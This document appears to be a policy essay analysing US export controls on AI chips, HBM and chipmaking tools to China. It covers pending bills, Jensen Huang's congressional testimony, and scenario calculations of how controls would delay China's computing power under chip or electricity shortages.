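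*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also includes language on remote access. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the defence package in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

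The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after exporting them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows "periodic" inspections as one way to meet it. Rehman reasonably objects that a company expecting a visit could move the evidence before the auditors arrive, and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. Software location checks, which the bill also permits, would be harder to prepare for.

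The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. An earlier draft banned the companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version would allow it with American permission.

### Huang before the Senate

Huang told the Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His written statement listed Nvidia's response, including a new chief compliance officer and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Huang added that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

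Banks accused Huang of changing sides, saying that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill to restrict chip exports and that Huang was now claiming to support it. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

According to the transcript that Hendrix published, Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut". How much that would accomplish depends on whether chips or electricity limit China's AI computing power.

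### If China is short of chips

In this case, every chip that reaches China adds its full computing power. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add 600,000 H100-equivalents as soon as a data centre installed them. Cheap and plentiful electricity makes export controls more valuable, as Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang, because it lets China use any extra chip immediately, while a country with little spare grid capacity might have to leave the same chip in a warehouse.

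Chinese companies probably wouldn't buy fewer Huawei chips yet if Nvidia sold more in China. Huawei's output depends on how much HBM it can get, and its prices have been rising, so it should still be able to sell everything it makes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise concludes that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. Imports would start to replace Chinese chips only when Huawei could make more than its customers wanted.

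### If China were short of electricity

It seems to follow that extra chips would then be useless to China, but this isn't quite right. A company with no spare power can switch off an inefficient chip and give its electricity to a better one. What the new chip adds is

*gain = computing power of the new chip − computing power of the old chips that used the same electricity*

An H200 needs about 1.7 kilowatts at the site. On the earlier power estimates, the same electricity would yield 0.65 H100-equivalents by running 0.85 of a 910C, or 0.29 by running 0.59 of a 950DT. The table shows the same calculation for the average Nvidia chip of 2026, assuming it provides 3.9 H100-equivalents and needs 3 kilowatts.

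| H100-equivalents added by one imported chip | China short of chips | Short of power, replacing 910Cs | Short of power, replacing 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Average Nvidia chip made in 2026 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Even with no electricity to spare, China would get 70–90% of the benefit of Nvidia's newest chips. H200s would help much less. Replacing an H100 with an H200 would add no computing power, because both chips do the same amount of arithmetic with the same amount of power. A power shortage would therefore weaken the case for banning older chips, but a ban on Blackwell and its successors would still make sense.

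Few people on the electricity side of the debate believe China is short of power. Huang said China has fully powered data centres standing empty. His case against controls depends on China having plenty of both chips and electricity, so that more of either would make little difference.

### If China will soon make enough chips

Musk expects good Chinese chips by about 2029 or 2030. If he is right, controls can only delay China, and the length of the delay depends on how fast its computing power is growing:

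*delay in years = log(computing power without controls ÷ computing power with controls) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)*

If controls halve China's computing power and it doubles every year, they hold China back by one year.

Huang has given an idea of how much China might buy. On a 2025 earnings call, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). At $40,000 each, $50 billion would buy 1.25 million B300s. A B300 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so these would add 2.8 million H100-equivalents to the 1.1 million that Chinese manufacturers should make in 2026. China would then add 3.6 times as much computing power as it would with its own chips alone. If its output doubles every year, keeping the B300s out delays China by 1.8 years.

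This is an upper estimate, because some of the $50 billion would go to networks and other equipment, and because some restricted chips get past the controls. Adding the restricted Nvidia chips that may already be in China raises the starting figure from 1.1 million to about 2.5 million and cuts the delay to 1.1 years. On these rough numbers, smuggling removes about 40% of the delay that controls could cause.

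Faster growth in China would also shorten the delay. If Chinese output tripled every year, even controls without leaks would delay China by only 1.2 years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would need 12 to 18 days to produce as much computing power as the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, compared with about eight months in 2026. A ban that covers only today's chips therefore loses value quickly if Musk is right.

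### If the United States is short of electricity

An American power shortage might seem a good reason to sell chips to China, because American companies could give up the Nvidia chips they can't power without losing any computing power. The H200 looks like a good candidate for export. It does less than half as much work per kilowatt as the average new Nvidia chip, so an American company short of power would rather have a new chip.

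But Nvidia has to make H200s from the same scarce supplies as B300s. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's finding that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have struggled to keep up with demand for AI chips. An H200 contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 contains 288, so the memory in 600,000 H200s would be enough for about 294,000 B300s. American companies could install those B300s in other countries if the US grid couldn't supply enough power.

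The January rule is meant to prevent this. A seller must promise not to divert foundry capacity or delay American orders, but the listed conditions don't mention memory or packaging separately. Officials would also struggle to prove that the HBM in a chip sold to China would otherwise have gone into one for an American buyer.

Selling China chips that already exist and have no other buyer would not leave American users with fewer chips, but it could still end the United States' lead. In the earlier example, Country B has 4 million chips and Country A has 1 million, and each has enough power for 2.5 million. If B sells its 1.5 million idle chips to A, B earns money and keeps the same computing power, but A's computing power rises to match it.

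People who worry most about the American grid should be especially reluctant to sell chips to China. If a power shortage slows American growth, the United States is less likely to make up for whatever China gains.

### Chips, memory and tools

Controls on finished chips, HBM and chipmaking tools take effect at different speeds. A finished chip can be in use within weeks. HBM has to be assembled with logic dies first, and Huawei needs a supply of those too. Chipmaking tools take longer still, since a factory has to install them, develop a process and improve its yields, but they can then produce chips for many years.

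| If this view is right | Finished chips | HBM | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is short of chips | Largest effect now | Largest effect in the next year or two | Decide how long the shortage lasts |
| China is short of electricity | Ban keeps out efficient chips | Little effect | Slow improvements in efficiency |
| China already has enough chips | Little effect beyond lost sales | Little effect | Matter only if China comes to need better chips |
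| China will soon make enough | Ban loses value every year | Delays the increase | Matter most |

HBM gets less attention in Congress than Nvidia's chips, but it may be just as important. Dylan Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make 5 million chips if it had unlimited memory. That would exceed its expected 2026 output by about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly what $50 billion of B300s would provide. This is an extreme case, because Huawei would need around 50 million HBM stacks, nearly four times what Chinese companies stockpiled, and the rest of the world is short of HBM too.

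Announcing export controls before they take effect can give buyers time to stockpile, as the HBM controls did. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and the deadline. If Huawei had put them all into 910Cs, they would have supplied 700,000 chips, or about 530,000 H100-equivalents. That month may have given China nearly as much computing power as all the H200s now in Hong Kong. The MATCH Act would give allied governments five months, and Chinese factories could use that time to order machines.

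Controls on chipmaking equipment matter most to those who think the contest will continue into the 2030s. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, told senators in June that these controls were crucial to America's lead, which "has to be sustained". They can also work sooner than people expect if they cover servicing, since a factory that can't get parts or repairs may lose output it already has. The MATCH Act now allows servicing with permission, so its effect will depend on how often the US government grants permission.

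### The case against controls

Huang's stronger objections to export controls are the ones that don't depend on electricity. ABC News reports that he told House members on 1 December that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, and that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He accepted that national security requires some limits, but wants American companies to compete within them.

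The most obvious cost of export controls is lost revenue. Nvidia could have used revenue from China to develop better chips, and the US government would have received some of it. The H200 arrangement puts a 25% tariff on chips passing through the United States, which would be about $600 million on a quarter's sales of $2.4 billion. Tool controls also hurt allies. Faisal reports that ASML expects around 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

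Huang also worries about losing developers. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is valuable partly because so many people know it and write programs for it. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's CANN instead, they will find its faults and write the missing tools. The models they publish may then run best on Huawei's chips, which would make those chips more attractive in other countries. This is a real danger in the long run, but for now Huawei can't make enough chips even for China, so it can't take many foreign customers from Nvidia.

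Export controls also protect Huawei from competition. Huawei can charge almost as much for a 950DT as Nvidia does for a B300, because most of its customers can't legally buy the Nvidia chip. It can spend the extra income on factories and engineers. If Nvidia could sell freely, Huawei would have to cut its prices or lose customers, and it would have less to invest.

The best argument for selling chips to China is probably that American sales would take customers away from Huawei, but that works only if Beijing allows the sales. In 2026 the United States opened the market to the H200, and Beijing closed it again to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing would find it harder to turn down Blackwell chips, which are much better than anything Huawei makes, but it could still ration them so that Huawei kept enough customers. China would then get both Nvidia's computing power and a protected chip industry.

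Unlike Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, also wants to keep the controls, because he expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. If Huawei can't fill the gap, a ban on Nvidia's chips leaves China with less computing power for years, even if Huawei profits from it.

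As a compromise that addresses the protected-market argument, Washington could allow sales of some older chips to China to reduce demand for Huawei's, while keeping strict controls on HBM and tools so that Huawei couldn't easily expand. The January rule did roughly this. The approach makes sense if losing a sale today does Huawei lasting damage. But while Huawei can sell every chip it makes, the policy gives China more computing power immediately and may never weaken Huawei.

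### Whether controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking

Supporters of the self-sufficiency argument can point to a lot of progress. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives the most famous example, the Huawei phone of September 2023, which had a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC even though the controls were supposed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres. Since then, CXMT has produced samples of HBM3E, a Shanghai company has begun making lithography machines, and DeepSeek has prepared to train a leading model on Huawei's chips. Chinese companies had much less reason to attempt any of this when they could buy foreign equivalents.

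But the 7-nanometre chip is poor evidence that controls backfire, because SMIC made it on ASML machines that the rules still allowed it to buy. CSIS makes a similar point about the first chip controls, of October 2022. It argues that US officials focused too much on the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could easily understate or leave adjustable, and underestimated how much a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Because the controls were weak in both cases, their failures are little evidence of how China would respond to strong ones.

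Huawei's rising output also owes less to Chinese manufacturing than it seems to. Its 2024 and 2025 chips depended heavily on dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung, and few of its 2026 chips contain Chinese HBM. Huawei still relies on a stockpile of foreign parts, so export controls have not made China self-sufficient.

Beijing already wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 US controls, and had set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. The controls surely made the effort more urgent and brought in private companies that had been happy with Nvidia's chips. But they also cut off access to the best chipmaking machines, which made every step slower and more expensive. So far the harm from losing the machines seems to be larger than the boost from the added urgency, since SMIC's best transistors are half as dense as TSMC's and no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late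 November.

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, and the balance could change. Chinese companies' current spending on toolmaking may not produce much until after 2030. If it eventually gives China a complete supply chain of its own, the United States will have gained several years of advantage but lost its influence over Chinese chipmaking. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether one thinks the next few years of AI matter most or expects a competition lasting decades.

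### Does China have enough chips or want more?

Huang told Patel in April that China had plenty of chips. In December Huang wrote that China, like every other major power, "wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips". He also values the Chinese market at $50 billion. It is hard to see why Chinese companies would spend so much on more chips if China already had all the computing power it could use.

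Huang's remarks to Patel suggest how the two claims can both be true. He was arguing that China has enough chips to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview. A country with enough chips for that might still want more and better ones, to expand its computing capacity or to save electricity.

The two views lead to different policies. If the aim of export controls is to stop China from training even one dangerous model, Huang may be right that it is too late. But computing power also determines how many experiments a developer can run, how soon it can train its next model and how many copies of each model can work at the same time. Moonshot expected to release major models half as often if it lost its overseas chips. If a government wants to limit how much China can do with AI, the $50 billion that Huang would like to earn there is a measure of how much computing power the controls are withholding.
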